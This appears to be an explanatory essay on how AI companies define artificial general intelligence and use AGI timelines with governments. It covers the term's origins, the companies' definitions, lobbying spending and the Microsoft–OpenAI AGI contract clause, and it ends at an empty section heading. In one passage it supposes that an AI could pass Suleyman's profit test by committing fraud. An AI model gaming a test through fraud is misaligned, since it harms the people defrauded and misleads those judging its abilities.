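# Artificial general intelligence as a policy claim: what companies mean by it and why they bring its dates to governments

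## What artificial general intelligence is and how the term reached governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans set the standard and who judges. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a fairly demanding definition. It defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even difficult projects that run for months. Several companies say they intend to build AGI, and METR cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

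Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas, and people often confuse it with AGI. A timeline is a stated date, range or probability for when AGI will arrive, such as "by 2030" or "even odds within ten years".

For a long time, only researchers and futurists cared about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Now the heads of AI companies give timelines for it to legislators, ministers and regulators, often while asking for public money, power supply, export controls, testing rules or exemption from rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, counts leaders of the foremost AI laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, Sarma and colleagues add, governments would have to radically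 compress much of their preparation, and events might overtake it altogether.

### Breadth and level

The word "general" describes how broad a system's abilities are, not how strong they are. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person and can do nothing else, so it is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text, were general even though they were barely articulate, because a user could ask them about almost anything. Both examples come from Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

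AGI usually means AI that can handle a broad range of tasks at a level near that of humans. ASI is further up the same scale. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, told Musser that nothing special happens at the human level, which he called "an arbitrary point".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AI became broad enough to count as AGI years ago. Although developers train language models only to predict the next word, he argues that doing this for any text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters this task also learns many others. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone with brain damage may lose speech and still play chess. Agüera y Arcas holds that language models have no such clean division. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unconvinced because he thinks a truly intelligent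 system should not have to train on the whole internet first. His objection concerns how the system learns, so a person could accept every test result Agüera y Arcas might produce and still agree with Bach.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team proposed a grading scheme that separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. The scheme classifies systems as narrow or general, then rates their performance from "emerging" to "superhuman", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reported in 2024. Everyday usage blurs breadth and performance. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI really mean ASI, or wonder whether the machine has a soul.

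This is a nuisance for researchers and a bigger problem for legislators. A legislator who hears that AGI is two years away may picture software that can do the work of a competent office worker, or a machine that outthinks every scientist on Earth, and the two would call for quite different laws. Sarma and colleagues also point out that systems well short of general intelligence could pose significant risks in hacking, biological research and persuasion. An official who assumes the risks begin with AGI may therefore act too late.

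### From a paper about war to a company goal

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud wrote at the University of Maryland for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. American military planners were then thinking about "global peer competitors" who might challenge the United States between 2005 and 2025. Gubrud thought that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build products and copies of themselves, would upset their plans.

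He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, because neither side could expect a meaningful victory, and that factories that copy themselves would break it. Their output would double with every generation, so a country that started one generation after its rival would face roughly twice the force, and the ratio would double again with each further generation of delay. Two equally matched powers would each feel pressure to begin arming first and, once armed, to strike first.

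Gubrud thought AI could bring on the same crisis without nanotechnology, because people limit industrial production and war. They get tired, make mistakes, and resist when leaders push them into pointless conflicts. With a general replacement for the human brain, a military machine could run itself and go into action without delay or refusal. *Nanotechnology and International Security* therefore defines AGI as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

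Gubrud also thought that both technologies might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He wanted a global treaty against weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament and, eventually, a single international security system. The phrase was therefore accompanied from the start by a definition, a date and a request to governments, a combination that now draws suspicion when a chief executive uses it. Gubrud was writing from a university and asking for restraint.

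Present-day usage has a separate origin, though. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects and needed a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in circulation, but it made everyone else's work sound weak, and philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book's publication to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007.

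A small community adopted the name. Its members felt that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and they wanted to return to the original goal of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the group was wasting their effort. She also noted that many of the supposedly narrow projects later contributed to advances in machine intelligence.

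In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said that a main goal of promoting the field was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects more easily, though he also wanted to encourage AGI research in general. His collaborator Bruce Klein had tried and failed to recruit investors, and concluded that they should first raise AGI's profile. That led to a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a conference at the University of Memphis in 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel realised how many researchers had been hiding their interest in AGI for fear of damaging their reputations.

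That interview is relevant to the motives of today's executives because it shows one person, Goertzel, promoting AGI both because he believed in it and because he needed funds, with no sign that he felt a conflict between the two. It is not evidence of the executives' own motives, since he was describing a handful of enthusiasts who paid for their first workshop themselves.

The goal of building AGI soon spread from the AGI community to companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, among others. Hassabis named AGI as his aim in a talk in San Francisco in August 2010, though Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that he hesitated just before saying the word. Google later bought the company, and Google DeepMind still describes its work as leading "ultimately" to AGI, which it expects could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. OpenAI included the goal in its 2018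 Charter, which defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work".

Later definitions dropped tasks such as running a mine or flying an aeroplane. Robots were still struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This is a much lower bar than Gubrud's, which is one reason OpenAI could suggest in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, although by some older definitions it had not.

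### Three events behind one date

Even people who agree on a definition can talk past each other about timelines, because "when AGI arrives" may refer to any of three events. Sarma and colleagues, whose text language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, separate them like this:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
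- **Deployment:** businesses and the public have the ability in widely used products and everyday work.
- **Transformation:** the effects begin to show in measurements of productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI in 2030 and an economist who predicts that AI will not visibly raise national productivity before 2060 could both be right. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. If a laboratory had AGI in 2030, its customers began using it at once, and productivity gains followed at the pace of electrification, those gains would appear between 2050 and 2070.

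Electrification may be a poor guide. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around the electric motor, while a software company can reach its customers over the internet in an afternoon, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable system would help to speed up its own adoption. But law, regulation or strategy might delay deployment by keeping a finished system inside the company for some time. Nobody knows how long the gaps will be, so an official can infer little from a date for capability about the dates of the other two events.

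Whether AI's capabilities or its economic effects matter more to an official depends on the official's job. A security agency has to watch capabilities, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it. A labour or education ministry can usually wait for evidence of change in the economy. AI researchers mostly forecast capabilities, while economists mostly forecast economic effects, so a date from an AI company probably refers to when its own laboratory will achieve the capability. A labour minister who takes it as the date of mass unemployment could be decades early.

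### How companies reach officials

An executive who testifies before a legislature answers questions in public, and anyone can later compare the transcript with events. Written submissions also leave a record. Agencies often invite comments before they settle a rule or a strategy, and companies tend to use these comments to set out what they want in some detail. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) treats such comments as a way for evidence to reach regulators. Private briefings usually leave no public record, and outsiders learn of them through leaks or later recollections, if at all. When a company and a government jointly announce an investment or an agreement, both have reasons to make it sound historic.

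OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

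These sums measure lobbying effort, but they are not evidence that anyone mentioned AGI in the meetings the lobbyists arranged. The companies also want different things, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight. The claim itself has to be found in the texts and the testimony.

By 2024 the term had also entered some governments' strategies and policies. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that changing the definition could change how officials apply those policies, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thought it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition in use. So when a company tells a government that AGI is near, how broad a system does it mean, at what level, and at which of the three stages? And why does it tell governments, when the same statement could be an honest warning, a bid for money or lighter rules, or both?

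## How the companies define AGI in their own publications

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI, and a system could meet one but not the other. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles that was still on the company's website in June 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company's About page used the same words in 2024, under the heading *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

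The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand separate programs might together satisfy its definition if each could work unsupervised and do one kind of office job better than people, even though none of them would be generally intelligent. A brilliant adviser that did nothing until somebody asked it a question might not satisfy the definition, despite its general intelligence, because it would not act on its own.

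In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five new principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The text uses the term AGI twice, in the mission statement and in a passing mention of "other AGI efforts", and defines it neither time. Altman worries instead about a handful of companies controlling superintelligence. The mission sentence is the same as in 2018, except that it no longer explains what AGI means, though heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated the text as redefining OpenAI's purpose.

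### The Charter definition word by word

The Charter does not specify how to measure "most" work. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, sixty nurse, cook, build and drive for $30,000 a year each, and forty work at computers for $90,000 each. An AI system outperforms all forty desk workers at everything they do but can do none of the other jobs. If work is measured by headcount, the system covers 40 percent of it and is not AGI, but if work is measured by wages, it covers $3.6 million of $5.4 million, or two thirds, and is AGI. Because the Charter does not exclude physical work, the choice of measure also largely determines whether AGI needs robots.

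"Economically valuable" covers only work that somebody pays for, so childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does the same work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She says the wording favours productivity over care and ethical judgement, and she sees no reason why money should set the threshold for general intelligence.

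The economic value of work also changes when machines take it over. Once a program translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of what people pay for, so the program's success counts for less towards "most" economically valuable work. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the paid work of 2018 but not of 2026, because people had moved to work it could not do. The Charter gives no base year for the comparison. Altman raised a similar difficulty with CNBC in August 2025, in an interview reposted in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI ... is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). He said that one definition of AGI is AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but that the nature of work keeps changing.

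"Outperform" is stricter than "match", so a system that only equalled human professionals at every job in the economy would not qualify. The Charter also doesn't mention cost. If software drafted slightly worse contracts than a lawyer for a hundredth of the fee, many clients would use it, and the lawyer might lose her job to a system that had never outperformed her. Expert surveys often use a milestone that does include cost, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

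The word "humans" is also ambiguous. The standard could be a typical accountant or the best accountant in the country, which is a much higher bar, and Sarma and colleagues list definitions of both kinds that forecasters use. The standard also depends on whether the accountant may use her own software. If she has the latest AI tools, every new product raises the bar for the next one.

Other people's paraphrases of the OpenAI Charter leave out "highly autonomous". Sarma and colleagues define AGI as performing most economically valuable work "at or above human level" and call this similar to OpenAI's framing, but their version includes systems that only match humans and doesn't require autonomy. Heise online described the 2018 idea as AI "surpassing humans in many aspects", which ordinary software did decades ago. An official who reads a summary may come away with a definition that is much easier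 to meet than OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's powerful AI and the Nobel Prize comparison

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he prefers "powerful AI". EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) points out that the two concepts are rather similar. Amodei gives powerful AI six properties, the best known of which is that it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

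No human has ever met that standard. A Nobel laureate in medicine usually has only ordinary ability in mathematics and may not program at all. The standard is also more an illustration than a measurement, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering. Still, it specifies which humans AI is to be compared with, which the Charter does not.

Powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, also has every interface that a person working remotely has. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It needs no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei also requires that the developer can run millions of copies, which work much faster than people and can work separately or together. This requirement depends on the supply of chips as much as on the model, so a developer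 could have a model with the right ability and still not have powerful AI because it lacked the computers to run enough copies.

When the White House asked for advice on its AI plans in early 2025, Anthropic sent officials its own version of the list. The submission, Anthropic (2025), describes intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, where the essay had "smarter than". The difference is small and probably unintended, but under the new wording a system that only matches the prize winners would meet this criterion. The submission also illustrates the list with the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

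Amodei has otherwise kept his wording fixed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he repeats the 2024 definition in full and names this as the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Because he uses one definition for both the benefits and the risks, readers can compare what he promises with what he fears as claims about the same level of AI, which they cannot do with OpenAI's texts.

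### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has used the term AGI in more than one way. Its 2023 grading scheme has five levels of AGI. According to METR, the lowest, "Emerging", requires only the performance of an unskilled person on non-physical tasks, while the highest requires outperforming every skilled human. The scheme placed ChatGPT and Google's own Gemini on the lowest level, so in that sense the company has sold a kind of AGI for years. But *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a 2025 post by its staff, treats AGI as still to come and describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, tends to use a stricter definition in interviews, requiring all the cognitive abilities people have.

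In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders and later the head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an AI system given $100,000 could make $1,000,000 on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find a product, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange shipping and run the advertising, while a person opened the bank account and signed the papers. Suleyman called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it a stage on the way to AGI.

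The test is attractive because checking whether an account holds a million dollars requires no argument about intelligence. But the result depends on market conditions as well as the system's ability. The first system to try might find an easy profit. If ten thousand copies tried in the same month, they would compete for the same customers, and most would fail despite being just as capable. A system could also pass by committing fraud successfully.

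Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers to measure AGI by its effect on the whole economy, and METR gives his threshold as 10 percent growth in world output. This measures economic transformation rather than capability, so AGI in Nadella's sense could arrive many years after AGI in anyone else's, or never.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that the company would build general intelligence. He told *The Verge* that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it, but he cared about its breadth. By July 2025 Meta's stated goal was "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence meant AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, defined AGI in an April 2024 interview as AI "smarter than the smartest human". On the scale most researchers use, both definitions are closer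 to superintelligence than to AGI.

| Wording | Which tasks | Compared with which humans | Physical work | Autonomy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | "Most economically valuable work" | "Humans", no level given | Not excluded | Required | Not stated |
| OpenAI, later phrase (2023) | Not stated | "Humans", no level given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, powerful AI (2024, repeated 2026) | Most relevant fields, and remote computer work | Nobel Prize winners | Only through equipment a computer can control | Required, for tasks lasting up to weeks | Not stated |
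| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Most cognitive tasks" | "Humans", no level given | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated |
| Suleyman's test (2023) | Running an online shop at a profit | None, only a sum of money | Left to suppliers | Required, with a person to sign | The bank balance |
| Meta, superintelligence (2025) | "In every way" | "Human intelligence", no level given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
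| Musk, for xAI (2024) | Not stated | "The smartest human" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column has the fewest entries because only Suleyman names a judge or a procedure. In practice, then, each company can announce AGI whenever it likes, and its critics can dispute the claim indefinitely.

### What the words commit a company to

In its Charter, OpenAI attached a promise to its definition of AGI. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

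It is unclear when this promise would apply. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, which is roughly the two years in the Charter. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. It could reply that powerful AI is not the Charter's AGI, that "could emerge" means less than even odds, or that Anthropic was not ahead of it. Each reply is reasonable, and the Charter rules out none of them. Altman's 2026 principles include a milder expectation, that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

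A company's published definition of AGI shows what it has told the public it is aiming for, and old copies let anyone see whether the definition has changed. But it is poor evidence of how staff decide whether to release a model or sign a deal. In a contract with Microsoft, OpenAI reportedly agreed to a very different standard for AGI, $100 billion in profits. The companies have also mostly left AGI out of their safety decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks built on capability thresholds, which are specific dangerous abilities that trigger extra precautions whether or not the system counts as AGI. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for AI that can do AI research on its own. These frameworks are a better guide to when a company would slow down than its mission statement is.

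### Altman and Brockman on the word

Altman has sometimes sounded certain that AGI is near and at other times unsure that the term means much. Late in 2024 he predicted that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's 2023 promise that AGI would "elevate humanity". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Asked about AGI on CNBC's *Squawk Box* that August, just after the release of GPT-5, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, treated the change as part of a wider trend of AI companies losing enthusiasm for the term.

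Sam Altman told *Forbes*, for a profile, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took it back, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still need many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item from *The Verge*.

Altman made his harshest comments in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, the first episode of a podcast from Sources, released on 1 September 2026. Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would look at current models and agree. When the interviewer asked how significant it would be to declare AGI, Altman said it would not be significant. He said people at OpenAI talk much more about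 a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and had nothing to lose by it, since nobody could agree on a definition. The following Monday Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, posted that "AGI has arrived".

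Part of Altman's view has been steady. *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and someone who believes that will naturally see little use in asking whether AGI has arrived, especially as systems get closer to it. But he now seems to attach less importance to that point. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, while by late 2024 Altman expected AGI to matter less than people thought. If those risks now lie with superintelligence, the old warnings about AGI need to be revised to refer to it, and the 2026 principles don't make that change.

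OpenAI also cannot easily dismiss AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, because its mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepted Altman's description in comments to Information Age, but added that the term is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks must achieve AGI to keep raising money.

### Whether to keep the word

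There is a decent case for leaving the term loosely defined. People still argue about what privacy is, and those arguments have helped the concept keep up with new technology. Researchers may also want a common direction before they can define the end goal. A more exact term might have split the small group that adopted the name AGI in the 2000s. Where vagueness does harm, someone can write a better definition. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to do this in 2023 by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks.

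Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, take the opposite side. They grant the point about privacy, but object that people use "AGI" as though its meaning were settled, even though they don't think a contested term is bad in itself. A company, a newspaper and a research paper can all use "progress towards AGI" to refer to different machines, and so appear to agree when they don't. Developers can exploit this because they control the details of what gets built. They can choose a meaning that their product happens to meet while outsiders assume it meets another, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "conceptual arbitrage".

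They also object that the Charter's economic wording reflects a goal chosen because of incentives rather than scientific or social merit. The field has made a similar mistake before, when the industry committed itself to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while researchers spent decades neglecting the neural networks that power today's AI. If AGI proved to be another such mistake, a field that had devoted most of its computing power to it would have few alternatives. They therefore want the field to pursue many specific goals at once, and to give other disciplines and the people affected by the technology a say in choosing them.

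They also find the term "general" ambiguous. They count eight senses of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and how well it copes with tasks it never saw in training. Most papers that rely on the idea leave the sense unspecified. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for and who will check that it works. Such a system is also hard for engineers to test under normal operating conditions, because its makers advertise it for every condition.

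Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. They think people attach so much hope and fear to "intelligence" and "generality" that interested parties will keep linking AGI to utopias and catastrophes, however carefully a researcher defines it, and will use those visions to ask for more power and resources. Brockman's briefing fits this worry fairly well. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed everyone to its era, and the headline came from the second remark.

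They argue more convincingly against making AGI the field's single goal than for giving up the word. If the field insists on one overall aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which any company could easily claim to do. They defend this aim by saying that researchers have established ways of checking whether a tool meets its users' needs. That is true for a hospital scheduling system, but it is much less obvious that researchers can check whether a tool benefits human beings in general.

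A new term does not by itself make a definition more precise. Meta moved from general intelligence to superintelligence, and its definition is still a single phrase. Amodei's "powerful AI" is clearer than the Charter's AGI because he wrote out what the system has to be able to do, for how long and with what equipment, and he could have used the same list to define AGI.

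## The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies put the Charter definition of AGI into their contract. Microsoft's commercial licence covered only what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies", a phrase that *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traced to the announcement of the deal. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no licence to the systems that qualified. The board had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement in 2023.

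The 36-page contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it repeats the Charter definition almost word for word but has "a highly autonomous system" in place of the Charter's "systems". A single system therefore had to meet the definition by itself, although a lawyer could have argued that many programs sold as one product are one system.

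Investors do not usually let the other side decide when their rights end, but Microsoft seems to have thought it was giving up little. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, told colleagues in emails from around the start of 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". GeekWire found the emails among the court documents. When the companies signed the clause, "everyone laughed at" it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. OpenAI, though, wanted the clause to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with one profit-seeking company.

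Under these terms, OpenAI decided whether AGI had been reached and stood to gain from declaring it early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and Microsoft could veto changes to OpenAI's structure because it had contributed 85 percent of the limited partners' capital. Declaring AGI on thin evidence would have antagonised the one partner OpenAI could not do without. The board could still act suddenly. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's executives heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before he did, which gave them reason to wonder how much notice the board would give before declaring AGI.

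### The $100 billion profit test

Microsoft committed another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI" to the contract. The Information described the test in December 2024, using documents OpenAI had given investors. According to the sentence Willison quotes from that report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors. The caps on those investors' earnings added up to about $100 billion.

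People often repeat this as a rule that AGI means $100 billion in profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described it similarly, but also explained that the companies had added the profit test to the Charter wording rather than replacing it. The Information's sentence is looser because it requires only the ability to make that much. OpenAI's board had to determine that its AI could earn such profits, and Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029, but it could in principle have passed the test before making any profit.

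Evidence from the Musk trial supports the size of the figure. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. A footnote added 20 percent a year from 2025, which would raise the $92 billion to about $191 billion after four increases. If the definition of AGI moved with the cap, a system that qualified in 2024 could have fallen well short four years later solely because the financial threshold had risen.

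"Sufficient AGI" makes more sense as a condition for repaying investors. OpenAI could leave the partnership once it could pay its investors everything it had promised them. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine had imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, ending the relationship and going back to benefiting humanity. Under this test OpenAI still had an interest in declaring AGI early, but Microsoft now had some control over the timing because it could dispute the calculation of whether OpenAI could pay.

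Accounts conflict on how much Microsoft stood to lose. One person told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) described very broad rights before AGI and limited access afterwards. The second account fits Microsoft's behaviour better, because Microsoft would have had less reason to fight the clause so hard in 2025 if it had been sure of its access until 2030.

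### The bargaining of 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company that year, and a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on its doing so by December. The conversion needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its own rights past 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft less than the 20 percent of revenue it then owed. One compromise under discussion was to replace "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence" in the contract. That would have pushed the trigger further into the future, but the companies could still have disagreed about what the new term meant.

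At the time, Altman was suggesting that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said in a podcast that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Under his own test, 10 percent growth in the world economy, Microsoft would have kept its rights for a very long time.

Each chief executive's view of the technology thus suited his company's position in the contract, but this does not show that the contract produced the views. Shum's email suggests that people at Microsoft doubted AGI before the clause existed, and that doubt may be why Microsoft agreed to it. Altman also did not always say what suited OpenAI. In August 2025, while the negotiations were still open, he played down the term "AGI" on television, although his company was using it as a bargaining chip.

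### The expert panel

The companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) listed its main terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Several rights and payments continued to depend on the panel's decision.

| Term | How long it would last | Who gained from AGI coming early |
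|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Neither |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole hosting of the service through which other firms' software uses OpenAI's models | Until AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel's verdict | OpenAI |
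| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology | Until a declaration of AGI | Microsoft |

Microsoft no longer risked losing the models, which had been its main worry, but OpenAI still had more to gain from an early verdict by the panel. GeekWire put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. If the 20 percent revenue share applied to all of it, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $4 billion for the year, and a verdict one year sooner would have saved OpenAI roughly that much. Microsoft now owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which reduced the conflict between the companies. As a shareholder, it would have recovered about $1.1 billion of the saving, for a net loss of about $2.9 billion.

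Neither company said who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what criteria they would use, an omission that The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized a week later. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* raised some of the same questions but said the deal had made AGI "a formal, technical milestone". Nothing in the published terms supports this, since the agreement changed who would apply the definition but left its meaning open.

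If the panel applied the Charter wording, two experts could read the same test results and vote in opposite ways because one measured "most" work by number of workers and the other by pay. A system that could do only desk work would score higher by pay, since desk work tends to pay better. OpenAI would therefore want economists who measured by pay, Microsoft would want economists who measured by number of workers, and the dispute over the word would probably have become a dispute over appointments to the panel. The panel would also have had no earlier cases to guide it, whereas courts have centuries of them to help apply vague words such as "reasonable".

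The panel was still a check on OpenAI, because the company could no longer approve its own claim to have reached AGI. The experts could reject a premature declaration, but under the published terms they could rule only after OpenAI had made one.

Outsiders could not tell which definition the panel would apply. The profit test had taken its figure from the cap on investors' returns, and the 2025 restructuring abolished the caps on Microsoft's returns, so the test is very unlikely to have survived in its old form. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their own arrangement still stood. Their joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), said that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" but did not give the definition.

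### A date and a sum of money

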